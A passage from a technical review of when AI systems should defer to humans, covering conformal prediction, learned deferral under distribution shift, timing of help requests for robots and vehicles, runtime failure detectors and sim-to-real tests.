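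Random checks also give the other methods the data they need. A clinic could check 5 per cent of all its cases and run adaptive conformal inference on only those. The method would then react more slowly, because three misses among the checked cases correspond to about 60 among all cases. Some checks should use a better picture or an examination of the patient, because the same blur can mislead both the detector and a dermatologist.

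### Learned deferral under shift

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) reviewed the limits of learning to defer and listed changing environments among the problems that neither that method nor its alternatives had solved.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold. The task was to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, in a dataset of about 101,000 retinal photographs, 3 per cent of which showed it. A good deferral method hands over the images the model would get wrong, so accuracy on the remaining images should rise as the method defers more.

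Even on ordinary images, both learned methods began to lose accuracy once they deferred more than a certain share of images, about 15 per cent for one and 40 per cent for the other. One method had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise, it consistently deferred images it would have got right. With the other method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the system defer less.

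Uncertainty thresholds did better overall, but not all of them worked. The best was SWAG, which samples several versions of a network from the last part of its training and measures how much they disagree. It kept working on noisy images. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units, did badly even on ordinary images. A Bayesian network also kept working on noisy images, but its uncertainty values were so small and close together that setting a threshold would be impractical.

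When the photographs came from a camera not used for the training images, no model classified them well enough for a test of deferral to make sense. The study also measured the model's accuracy only on the images it did not defer, so it does not show whether people would have done better on the deferred ones.

A system could instead use learned deferral on familiar cases and another rule on unfamiliar ones. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, based on work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. They find that distribution shift impairs learned deferral and recommend switching policies according to epistemic uncertainty. The details and figures here come from Pearson's earlier thesis of the same title (2024), which describes the experiments.

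The data imitate a real set of one million bank account applications, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent. A first model flagged about 29,000 applications as suspicious, of which 12 per cent were fraudulent. The deferral system then assigned each flagged application to a classifier or to one of several simulated experts. Pearson tested the system on the final month's applications after corrupting 20 per cent of them with random noise.

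The switching system estimates how common cases like the new one were in the training data, separately for fraudulent and legitimate applications. If the case is too unusual for both, its conformal set is empty and the system sends it to a person, preferably the one with the best average record. Otherwise, the learned deferral rule assigns the case. Under both rules, each person can take only a limited number of cases.

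A second design adjusts gradually instead of switching. As a case becomes less familiar, it moves the classifier's probabilities towards an even split and its estimate of each person's accuracy towards that person's average. For example, if the system estimates a 95 per cent chance that an expert is right about a case, her average accuracy is 75 per cent and the familiarity score is 0.2 out of 1, then blending the log-odds with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 81 per cent.

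The table shows the average cost per 100 flagged applications when the system deferred 40 per cent of them to a team of five experts. A missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm about 0.056.

| Noise | Switching | Gradual | Learned deferral alone | Unfamiliarity alone | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
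| Low, all features | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all features | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all features | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, switching led to an 18 per cent lower cost than learned deferral alone. When only the numbers were noisy, the difference was negligible. Each figure is the average of five runs, with margins of error mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

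A wider set of 500 test conditions supports switching. Learned deferral did better than deferral by unfamiliarity about 94 per cent of the time when noise was limited and people could take 40 or 50 per cent of the cases. Under medium and high noise, deferral by unfamiliarity did better about 78 per cent of the time.

Random noise is an easy test for this approach because it makes cases look unusual. At the higher noise levels, almost every corrupted application got an empty set. A fraudster who copies the details of a typical honest customer would look familiar, and the system would keep using its old estimates. The experts were simulated, so the results do not show how well real analysts judge corrupted records. The system deferred whole decisions, so applying it to concepts would require a familiarity check for each detector and records of how accurately people judge each concept.

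### What unlabelled data cannot settle

No method can certify that concept estimates are accurate after an arbitrary shift if it has only unlabelled cases. For example, specialists at two hospitals might label identical sets of photographs but disagree about the vessels in 20 per cent of them, because one hospital uses "irregular" only for severe cases. A method that uses only the photographs must give the same answers at both hospitals. If it answers every case, it gets each disputed photograph wrong at one hospital or the other, so its error rate is at least 10 per cent at one of them. Deferring the disputed photographs to specialists would avoid these errors, but the images don't show which ones are disputed.

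*Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for numerical predictions, the average loss of coverage is limited by the distance between the old and new data. A developer can't calculate that distance from new inputs alone, because it also depends on the true answers.

Unlabelled data can still warn of a problem. Concept entropy rose on noisy bird photographs, and a sudden increase in requests for human help or in unfamiliar cases is a good reason to collect labels. But these signs may also appear after a harmless change, such as a new border around every picture, and may be missing when a detector has become confidently wrong. When a clinic installs a new camera, the safest course is for people to judge every concept that a decision depends on until they have measured the detector's error rate on a random sample of the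 new photographs.

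## Asking in time: agents that act step by step

A moving agent can ask a well-chosen question too late. A car keeps getting closer to the school bus ahead while it waits for an answer, whereas a photograph of a mole stays the same while a dermatologist considers it. A moving agent also makes many decisions in a row, and a deferral threshold that is safe for one decision may be unsafe for all of them together.

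### The latest useful moment to ask

A request can prevent a mistake only while

time left before the action cannot be undone > transmission + human reading and answering + execution.

The latest useful moment to ask is when the agent has just enough time left to get an answer and act on it. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres a second, and its detector is unsure whether a bus ahead has its stop signals on. If an answer takes ten seconds, including transmission, the car covers 156 metres while it waits. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 41 metres. If the car holds its speed while waiting, it must therefore ask about 197 metres before the point where it has to stop, and at that distance the signals may be too small for anyone to read.

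The car therefore has to slow down first. If it has 80 metres left and keeps its speed, it reaches the stopping point in about five seconds. If it brakes gently, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, from the moment it sends the request, it takes just over ten seconds to cover the same distance and stops as the answer arrives.

Asking as early as possible isn't always best either, because the view improves as the car approaches and many doubts disappear without help. A sensible rule is to ask if the concept is still uncertain when the time left is only slightly longer than an answer takes. The time allowed for an answer should cover slow ones, such as the slowest 1 in 100, because the average response time is too short for about half of all requests.

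Answers can also go out of date. An operator may correctly report that the signals are off, and the bus driver may switch them on a second later. For a concept that can change, the system should record the moment the answer describes and keep checking for changes.

### Safe fallback states

A *safe fallback state* is one that the agent can reach in time and stay in without serious harm, whatever the human answers and however long the answer takes. Standing still behind the school bus usually qualifies, because it is the right action if the signals are on and causes only a short delay if they are off.

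Stopping can be dangerous in some settings. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air at all. Some agents have no neutral action. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) tests agents on tasks that include a diabetes simulator, where the agent chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The patient's blood sugar keeps changing while the agent waits, so giving no insulin is also a treatment decision.

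For an agent that acts step by step, the deadline for asking a human is the last point from which it can still reach a safe fallback. A self-driving car that is unsure whether it will fit beyond a railway crossing should ask at the stop line, because it can't safely wait on the tracks. Once no safe fallback remains, the agent has to use its current estimate to choose the action with the lowest expected harm.

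### Why small errors add up

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Keeping that chance to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per step.

Errors in successive video frames are rarely independent, because glare that causes a detection error in one frame usually causes one in the next. If each run has 100 steps, an agent with a 1 per cent error rate per step might make all its errors in one run out of 100, or one error in every run. The error rate per step is therefore a poor predictor of how many runs go wrong.

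Concept errors can severely reduce the performance of agents that act repeatedly. In a pole-balancing task, Raman and colleagues found that concept detectors with 85 per cent accuracy limited the agent to a score of 43 out of 100. With three concepts and 95 per cent accuracy, the agent scored 77.

Conformal prediction has a further difficulty here. An agent's action at one step affects what it observes at the next, so single steps are not exchangeable. One solution is to treat each whole run as a single case:

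1. The developer collects runs in which the agent took the right action at every step.
2. Each run gets the score of its worst step, which is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to a right answer.
3. The developer sets the cut-off from these scores in the usual way, for example with a permitted error rate of 10 per cent.
4. In use, the agent applies the same cut-off at every step.

If a new run's worst step is within the cut-off, so are all its other steps. So in at least 90 per cent of runs, every set contains the right answer, even if errors within a run are related. The agent can build each set as it reaches that step, without seeing the whole run in advance.

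The guarantee requires more labelling, because a calibration run with 100 labelled steps counts as only one case. It also requires the agent to ask more questions, because the worst step tends to be worse in longer runs, which raises the cut-off.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of calibrating whole runs for robots that plan with a language model. In its system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each of the five options a probability, and KnowNo uses these to form a conformal set. The robot carries out the action if the set has one member and asks a person to choose if it has more. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which bowl if the counter has a plastic one and a metal one on it.

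In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, with only partial information about those preferences. The target was success in 75 per cent of whole runs. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a chosen level.

| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a question | Runs with a question |
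|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler sets | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate, but KnowNo asked at least one question in 46 of its 50 runs. With so few runs, the margin of error on the 74 per cent success rate is about 12 percentage points.

KnowNo measures uncertainty about the next action rather than about a named concept. Its guarantee assumes that the scene description is accurate, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. If the camera system reports a metal bowl as plastic, the set may contain a single, dangerous action. In a kitchen test with a mobile robot and an 85 per cent target, KnowNo planned correctly 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks.

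In the kitchen test, KnowNo also used GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards certain answer letters whatever the question. KnowNo still planned correctly 87 per cent of the time, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67 per cent.

### Later planners that ask about actions

Several successors try to ask fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that its conformal sets more often contain a single action. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal task descriptions, consults a second language model when the first is uncertain. It keeps only the options that appear in both models' sets and asks a person if more than one remains. A second model can answer faster than a person, which helps when time is short. But the permitted error rates of the two sets add up, as they do in CoCoCo.

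The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other successors that distinguish ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks, or combine uncertainty about single steps with uncertainty about whole runs.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it plans. The robot generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each. A vision-language model describes each result in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and a second model judges which results fit the instruction. The conformal set can also include "none of the above".

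- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If the set has several members, the robot asks the person what they meant.
- If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take the controls.

The signal concerns the predicted outcomes of actions. A person can easily check the descriptions of these outcomes, but the descriptions are about the future and depend on the simulator and the captions being right.

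In Yuan and colleagues' tests, people intervened in 6 per cent of steps when the robot placed a cup in one of two bins. This compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 per cent when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control policy disagreed. For inserting a block into a hole, the rates were 5, 6 and 26 per cent. These rates do not measure waiting time, because a spoken question counted as one step however long the answer took. The robot also checked its plan only two or three times per run, whereas a car that re-estimates a concept ten times a second has far more chances to be wrong.

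### Uncertainty about named facts

A few systems measure uncertainty about facts of the scene, which is closer to deferral on concepts. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for a wheeled robot that must stay 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees. The robot divides its map into cells and keeps a conformal set of labels for each cell.

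The robot's route depends on these sets, so the guarantee has to hold for any route the robot might take. Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore scored each of 50 calibration environments by its worst labelling error across all cells, times and routes. They approximated all possible routes with ten per environment.

When a cell has several possible labels, the robot keeps the largest distance that any of them requires. In one test, a person stood half hidden among trees. The most likely label was "tree", but the possible labels also included "person", so the robot kept well away. If no route is safe under all the possible labels, the robot explores to reduce its uncertainty and never asks a person.

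With a 90 per cent target, the robot's label sets were all correct throughout the run in 90 per cent of 61 test environments. The robot completed 97 per cent of its missions, compared with 66 per cent for a planner that trusted the most likely label, but it travelled 72 metres on average instead of 49. When the researchers rearranged the trees and changed the lighting to dawn and dusk, the share of environments with fully correct label sets fell to 80 per cent and mission success fell to 93 per cent.

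A deferring system could do the same by first looking for an action that is acceptable for every concept value in the set. It would ask a human only if there is no such action or if the cautious action's drawbacks are too great. Slowing down is acceptable whether the school bus's signals are on or off, but driving past is acceptable only if they are off.

Two other systems respond to uncertain facts by taking another look. The system in Wu and Yu's *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) estimates relations such as "block A is on block B" in simulated block-stacking tasks, and looks closer when confidence is low. This raised success rates by 4.7 to 10 per cent, depending on the task. The robot in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) queries a vision-language model with several wordings of the same question, such as whether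 the cup is on the table. If the answers conflict, the robot moves and takes another picture. Looking again is a good first step if time allows, because it saves the operator's time for doubts that a better view cannot resolve.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) comes closest to deferral on a concept. Its planner finds routes under different assumptions about which uncertain obstacles the robot can pass, and it can ask a person whether a particular obstacle is passable. If the direct route and the detour begin with the same corridor, the robot can keep moving while it waits for the answer, as long as it asks early enough to get the answer before the routes divide.

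The best concept to ask about can also change during a run. In an example from Raman and colleagues, knowing a door's location is useful only if the agent can first get the key. They select concepts that distinguish situations requiring different actions, then let a simulated person correct a random half of them. After correction, agents with these concepts earned 87 per cent more reward than any alternative in one grid-world task, but only 0.5 per cent more in a boxing game. The experiment does not include a signal for deciding when to ask.

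### Learning when to yield control

An agent can also hand over control completely and take it back later. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. At each step, a rule decides whether the agent or an expert acts. The agent has mastered its training tasks but is tested on unfamiliar ones, and it never interacts with the expert during training.

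Choosing a threshold is difficult without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated both roles, training a weaker agent on only a few tasks and using the normal agent as its expert. They chose the rule that worked best for this pair, then tested it on the normal agent and the real expert.

The signals were the agent's action probabilities, its hidden features (the numbers inside its network) and its raw observations. None of them concerned named concepts. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Thresholds on action probabilities did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 environments.

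Better rules are possible. In 10 environments, performance rose substantially when Danesh and colleagues trained a rule directly with the expert on the test tasks, which a developer could not normally do. In 15 environments, such rules worked better when they used the raw observations as well as the agent's internal signals. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not develop uncertainty signals that are easy to extract.

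The experts were simulated and took over immediately, with a fixed penalty for each expert step. Because there was no delay, the results do not show whether an agent using any of these rules would ask early enough for a person to respond.

### Detecting failure during a run

Runtime failure detectors monitor a robot while it works and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) uses the hidden state of a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. A second, small network, trained on successful and failed runs, converts the hidden state into a failure score. On simulated tasks it was not trained on, SAFE had an average ROC-AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

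This seems to conflict with Danesh and colleagues' finding about hidden features. One possible explanation is that SAFE's robot models were much larger and had been trained on far more varied data. SAFE also learned from labelled failures, which the practical methods in the other study did not have.

A monitor that checks repeatedly needs a threshold set for the whole run, because false alarms add up over many checks. SAFE therefore calibrates a band that should contain the entire score curve of a new successful run with a chosen probability. The band can be wider where scores normally vary more. The probability guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it may not hold on new tasks because SAFE calibrates the band on familiar ones.

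*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a hidden-state signal with an action signal. Its detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both the robot's internal representation of the scene is unusual and its possible next movements are widely scattered. The table shows how the threshold affected the results across five tasks.

| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Average detection time (share of maximum run length) |
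|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| One constant for the whole run | 59% | 13% | 45% |

FIPER's main results use the first threshold, which the false-alarm guarantee does not cover. The guarantee covers the other two, but their false-alarm rates still exceeded the 1 to 10 per cent limits the researchers had set. Some of the successful test runs took place under changed conditions, where the guarantee does not apply. The researchers also calibrated on the same runs they had used to train part of the detector.

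Other detectors use different signals. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether successive planned movements are consistent and asks a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress from video. *INSIGHT* (2025) requests help based on how uncertainty in the model's action outputs changes over time. It worked most reliably when trained with detailed labels, and the paper found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses the model's hidden state and studies whether training and calibrating on altered versions of scenes makes detection more reliable under distribution shift.

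An alarm can be correct but too late. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers watched each run frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck. They could then compare the alarm with that moment as well as with the final result. For deferral, the more useful measure is the time between the alarm and the last chance to prevent harm. An alarm two seconds before a collision may be early enough for automatic braking, but not for a person who needs ten seconds to answer.

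These alarms also don't identify a concept to ask about. An operator who learns only that failure is likely has to work out what is wrong, so the response takes longer. A robot could use the alarm to enter a safe fallback state, then use its concept estimates to choose a question.

### Flickering estimates

Concept estimates can jump from one video frame to the next. Suppose a car asks its operator for help whenever it estimates the probability that a bus's stop signals are on at between 20 and 80 per cent. If the estimate hovers around 80 per cent, it may cross the threshold several times a second, causing the car to send repeated requests about the same bus.

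Averaging over recent frames reduces the repetition but delays the first request, leaving less time for an answer. Suppose the detector produces ten estimates a second and the probability falls suddenly from 0.95 to 0.70. The average of the last ten estimates takes seven frames to drop below 0.80, and the car travels another 11 metres in that time.

Averaging a detector's outputs across frames can also reveal uncertainty that isn't visible in any single frame. Flashing signals might make a detector alternate between 0.05 and 0.95. Neither value would trigger a request, but their average of 0.50 would. A detector that takes short video clips would be better, because it could learn to recognise flashing.

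Römer and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and speed in failure alarms. Alarms based only on the current step went off falsely in most successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of the run improved accuracy but made detection much slower, and it identified failed runs mainly because they lasted longer. A sliding window over recent steps greatly reduced false alarms with only a slight delay. The developer should calibrate the cut-off on the smoothed score, because a cut-off set for single steps does not carry over to averages.

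Separate thresholds for making and cancelling a request can prevent repeated requests without delaying the first one. The car could ask when the probability enters the range from 20 to 80 per cent, and cancel the request only when the probability falls below 10 or rises above 90 per cent. According to *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), a robot-learning method called LazyDAgger reduced switching between a robot and an expert by using different conditions for starting and ending expert control. The system can also allow only one open request per bus.

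Slowing down and asking can have different triggers. Braking briefly without need does little harm, so the car can begin to slow at the first uncertain frame and contact the operator only if the uncertainty lasts.

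## Testing the trigger: from simulation to the real world

The trigger is the rule that decides when a system asks a person. It is easiest to test in simulation, where the true value of every concept is known and a crash harms nobody. But a detector can make different mistakes in the real world, and the trigger has to catch those too. Tests with small robots playing tag give the most direct evidence of how concepts fail between simulation and the real world.

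### Robots playing tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained two defenders to keep two attackers away from a goal. A robot can tag an opponent that is close and in front of it, which removes that opponent from play. The attackers sweep in from the left or right, or move at random. The defenders learned by trial and error in simulation, and the researchers then ran the trained system unchanged on four Khepera IV robots in a play area less than 2 metres across.

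Before each action, the defenders' model estimates five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is within tagging range, which strategy the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue (the target), and the relative orientation and position of each opponent. The table gives the results for the version that uses all five kinds and has no residual layer.

| | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
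| Range estimates wrong | 4% | 4% |
| Strategy estimates wrong | 7% | 53% |
| Target estimates wrong | 20% | 92% |
| Orientation, mean squared error | 0.10 | 3.48 |
| Position, mean squared error | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Games won, no corrections | 83% | 25% |
| Games won, every concept corrected | 84% | 95% |

The orientation figures correspond to a typical error of about 18 degrees in simulation and 107 degrees on the real robots. Random guessing would give an error of about 104 degrees.

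The model received each robot's position and orientation from a motion-capture system, so poor images cannot explain these failures. Zabounidis and colleagues point to differences in movement. The real robots accelerate and turn differently than the simulated ones, and a tagged robot, which vanishes in simulation, has to be driven off the field and gets in the way. Even so, the orientation error is surprisingly large for a model that receives orientations as input. A mistake in converting the measurements to the model's format could produce a similar error.

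In the corrected games, an algorithm supplied the true value of every concept at every step, and the defenders won 19 of 20 real games instead of 5. With so few games, the 95 per cent intervals for the win rate are wide, at about 75 to 99.9 per cent with corrections and 9 to 49 per cent without. They do not overlap, however, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. The corrected robots did better than they had in simulation, which the researchers attribute to the real attackers being slower and easier to tag.

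The algorithm that gave those corrections answered every question at every step, instantly and without mistakes, which no person could do. The result is therefore an upper limit on what human answers could achieve.

A second version of the model had a residual layer but only the first three concepts. It won two of its real games (10 per cent), and none when the algorithm corrected its concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that corrections did not help because the residual layer carried distorted information past the corrected concepts, a case of leakage. But this version also had no orientation or position concepts to correct. When the researchers corrected only the same three concepts in the full model, it won 20 per cent of its games, so the missing concepts could account for much of the failure.

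### Would the robots have asked for help?

The experiment shows that concepts can fail and that correcting them can help. It did not include an uncertainty signal, so it does not show that the robots would have asked for help at the right times. The target errors do show that the detector was overconfident on the real robots. A detector that picks the likelier of two opponents must give that opponent a probability of at least 50 per cent. The choice was right 8 per cent of the time, so the detector's confidence was on average at least 42 percentage points too high.

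The error rates don't show how high those probabilities were. A trigger might still have worked if they were close to 50 per cent, but if they were close to 100, the robots would have pursued the wrong opponent without asking anyone.

For orientation and position, the model outputs a single number with no probability to compare against a threshold. A developer would have to add a measure of uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several trained models or a conformal prediction interval. These two concepts were also the most valuable to correct, as the next table shows.

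| Concepts corrected | Games won, simulation | Games won, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, strategy, target | 84% | 20% |
| Orientation, position | 78% | 80% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| All | 84% | 95% |

Correcting range, strategy and target worked as well as correcting every concept in simulation, but it did not help on the real robots. A developer who used the simulation results to choose the robots' questions would therefore have chosen the wrong ones.

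The table also shows that correcting four kinds of concept on the real robots gave a lower win rate than correcting only two of them. Zabounidis and colleagues offer two reasons. First, correcting range and target but not strategy made the strategy estimates worse. This is possible because corrections change how the defenders move, and therefore what the model observes next. Second, when only orientation and position were corrected, the robots collided more often, which made opponents easier to tag. Verghese and colleagues' explanation for harmful partial corrections may also apply, since the model may rarely have seen a true target combined with a wrong strategy in training.

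Chance could also explain the difference between the two win rates. They represent 12 and 16 wins out of 20 games, and a gap at least that large would appear about 30 per cent of the time if the two sets of corrections were equally good.

### A new retinal scanner

A medical system failed at the same point in the chain. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with two networks. The first turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease and image faults. The second uses the map to recommend how urgently to refer the patient. The map serves as the intermediate concepts, because a clinician can look at it and check whether it is right.

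The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5 per cent of 997 patients. For 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's device, it was wrong 46.6 per cent of the time. The first network had misread the unfamiliar appearance of the tissue as extra layers of retina. The researchers retrained that network after adding 152 partly labelled scans from the new device to its training data, and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4 per cent, or 4 patients in 116, which showed that the second network's rule for linking tissue to referral was already sound.

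Disagreement among the five copies of this system's first network was a possible trigger. The copies normally agree except where a scan is ambiguous. De Fauw and colleagues show an example from the new device in which the five maps differ strongly. They suggest that such disagreement could be used for automated quality control, but they did not measure how often it accompanied a wrong referral.

Suppose the copies had disagreed strongly on all 116 scans. A trigger based on disagreement would have sent every patient to specialists, including the 54 whose referrals were wrong and the 62 whose referrals were right. That would have been a good policy at the time, because five retina specialists, who also had the patients' notes and a photograph of the retina, had error rates between 1.7 and 3.4 per cent on the same patients. After the retraining, the model was about as accurate as the specialists,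 so sending them every patient would have wasted their time.

The original system's error rate also depended on the device. On 61 scans from a third manufacturer, it was 16.4 per cent, about a third of the rate on the second device.

### Calibrating in simulation

If labelled real data is scarce, a developer may have to calibrate the uncertainty signal in simulation as well. This worked in one experiment by Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), *Perceive With Confidence*, in which a four-legged robot crossed rooms full of chairs. A detector drew a box around each chair, and the system enlarged every box by a safety margin before planning a route.

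The margin comes from conformal prediction. In each of 400 simulated rooms, the researchers found the smallest margin that would enclose every visible chair from any of 2,000 sampled robot positions. This method scores each room by its worst case, as Sundarsingh and colleagues' planner does, so the margin does not depend on the robot's route. For a target of 85 per cent safe runs, the margin was 0.73 metres.

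In 30 real rooms, with chairs that the calibration had not included, the robot avoided collisions in 90 per cent of runs. With so few runs, the confidence interval is about 73 to 98 per cent, so the result is consistent with the 85 per cent target but does not confirm it. A comparison method, calibrated on the average position instead of the worst, added only 0.02 metres. It mistook part of a chair for free space in every run and hit a chair in half of them. The robot responded to uncertainty by staying farther from obstacles and did not ask a person for help.

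Two studies of spacecraft had the opposite result. Both used SPEED+, a dataset with about 60,000 computer-generated images of a satellite and 9,500 photographs of a physical model of it. The task is to estimate the satellite's pose (its position and orientation). Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, calibrated conformal regions to cover 90 per cent of rotation errors on generated images. The regions covered 21 to 38 per cent on photographs taken in diffuse light, and 9 to 15 per cent on those taken under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. Adjusting the network to the statistics of the new images raised coverage under the lamp to only 11 to 20 per cent.

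Dolgov's model estimates the pose directly. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) describes a system closer to a concept model, because it first locates 11 known points on the satellite. The system draws a circle of uncertainty around each point and keeps every pose that fits all the circles. If no pose fits, the empty set is a warning. If the set contains poses but not the true one, the system gives a wrong answer that looks normal, which Chenni and colleagues call a *silent failure*. When the circles were calibrated on generated images, up to 43.5 per cent of the photographs produced silent failures.

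The remedy changes only the calibration images. A separate network repaints the generated images to look like the photographs. The satellite stays in the same place, so the original labels remain correct. The repainting network needs only unlabelled photographs for training. This cut silent failures to at most 3.3 per cent and brought coverage back above its target for permitted error rates of 10 per cent or more. No theorem guarantees that it will work elsewhere, because repainted images only imitate real ones. The developer of a deferring system would also have to check how many more questions the larger sets caused.

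The results for the chairs and the satellite most likely differ because of the kind of input. Dixit and colleagues used depth measurements and built their simulated rooms from detailed computer models of real furniture. A satellite's appearance in a photograph depends on reflections from foil and metal, which the image generator only approximates. A developer can calibrate in simulation with more confidence when the simulator accurately reproduces what the sensor measures, but only a test on real data can confirm the calibration.

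### Triggers on real robots

An uncertainty signal can help a robot trained in simulation if the fallback is immediate. In *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots*, Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021) blended a learned navigation policy with a simple hand-written controller. The policy was an ensemble of separately trained copies, and the more their proposed actions varied, the less weight the policy received. For example, if the policy's variance was four times the controller's, the controller got 80 per cent of the weight.

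A learned policy without this safeguard failed on both of two routes through a cluttered office. The controller alone finished them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the policy and controller together took 135 and 117 seconds. The disagreement signal evidently rose in enough of the places where the controller was needed, although two routes are a small test. A controller takes over within a fraction of a second, so the signal did not have to come early enough for a person to respond.

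In much of the work that does involve people, the person decides when to step in. In *TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an operator watches a robot arm assemble furniture and takes control when it makes a mistake or gets stuck. In *GeCo-SRT* (2026), the operator intervenes when they anticipate a failure. These experiments show that human corrections can repair behaviour learned in simulation. They provide little evidence about triggers, because the operator makes the judgement that a trigger would have to replace.

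Jiang and colleagues did automate a related decision. They trained a correction policy on the operator's interventions, along with a gate that decides when to apply it, and the gate improved performance on the real robot. In experiments with a robot hand, however, *ReDex* (2026) found that a gated correction policy "rarely activates", even when training gave the corrections more weight. The overall success rate doesn't show whether a gate stayed inactive or activated and applied a bad correction, so a test has to record each activation as well as the final result.

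A trigger can also fail by making the robot ask all the time. Yuan and colleagues tested their robot on clear and ambiguous instructions and counted its questions separately for each, since a good trigger makes the robot ask only about the ambiguous ones. When the language model reasoned step by step before rating its options, the robot asked for clarification in nearly 100 per cent of cases. The 40 test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so the experiment does not show how the trigger behaves under distribution shift.

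### An acceptance test

Before relying on a trigger, a developer should measure three things on data from the new conditions:

- *Errors flagged*: of the concept estimates that are wrong, the share that prompt a question.
- *False requests*: of the estimates that are right, the share that prompt a question anyway.
- *Team accuracy*: how often the system and the person together are right, compared with the model alone and the person alone on the same cases.

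A system can flag every error by always asking a human, or avoid false requests by never asking, so either figure can look good by itself. The table gives invented results for a detector of irregular vessels, tested on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from a new camera.

| | Familiar images | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimates | 50 | 200 |
| Errors flagged | 45 (90%) | 120 (60%) |
| False requests | 105 (11%) | 180 (23%) |
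| Total questions | 150 | 300 |
| Accuracy, model alone | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy, person alone | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy, team | 98.9% | 89.0% |

On familiar images, the team does better than the person or the model alone. With the new camera, the system sends the person twice as many questions, but it makes four times as many errors, and 80 of them now pass unnoticed instead of 5. The person also gets only 90 per cent of answers right on the images the system sends, compared with 96 per cent before. The team is still better than the model alone, but a clinic that can afford to have a dermatologist look at every image would get better results without the detector.

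If the person answered the same number of questions about randomly chosen images from the new camera, 300 in all, accuracy would rise to about 84 per cent. The uncertainty signal therefore accounts for only 5 of the 9 points that the team gains over the model. The other 4 come from having a person answer 300 questions, even when the images are chosen at random.

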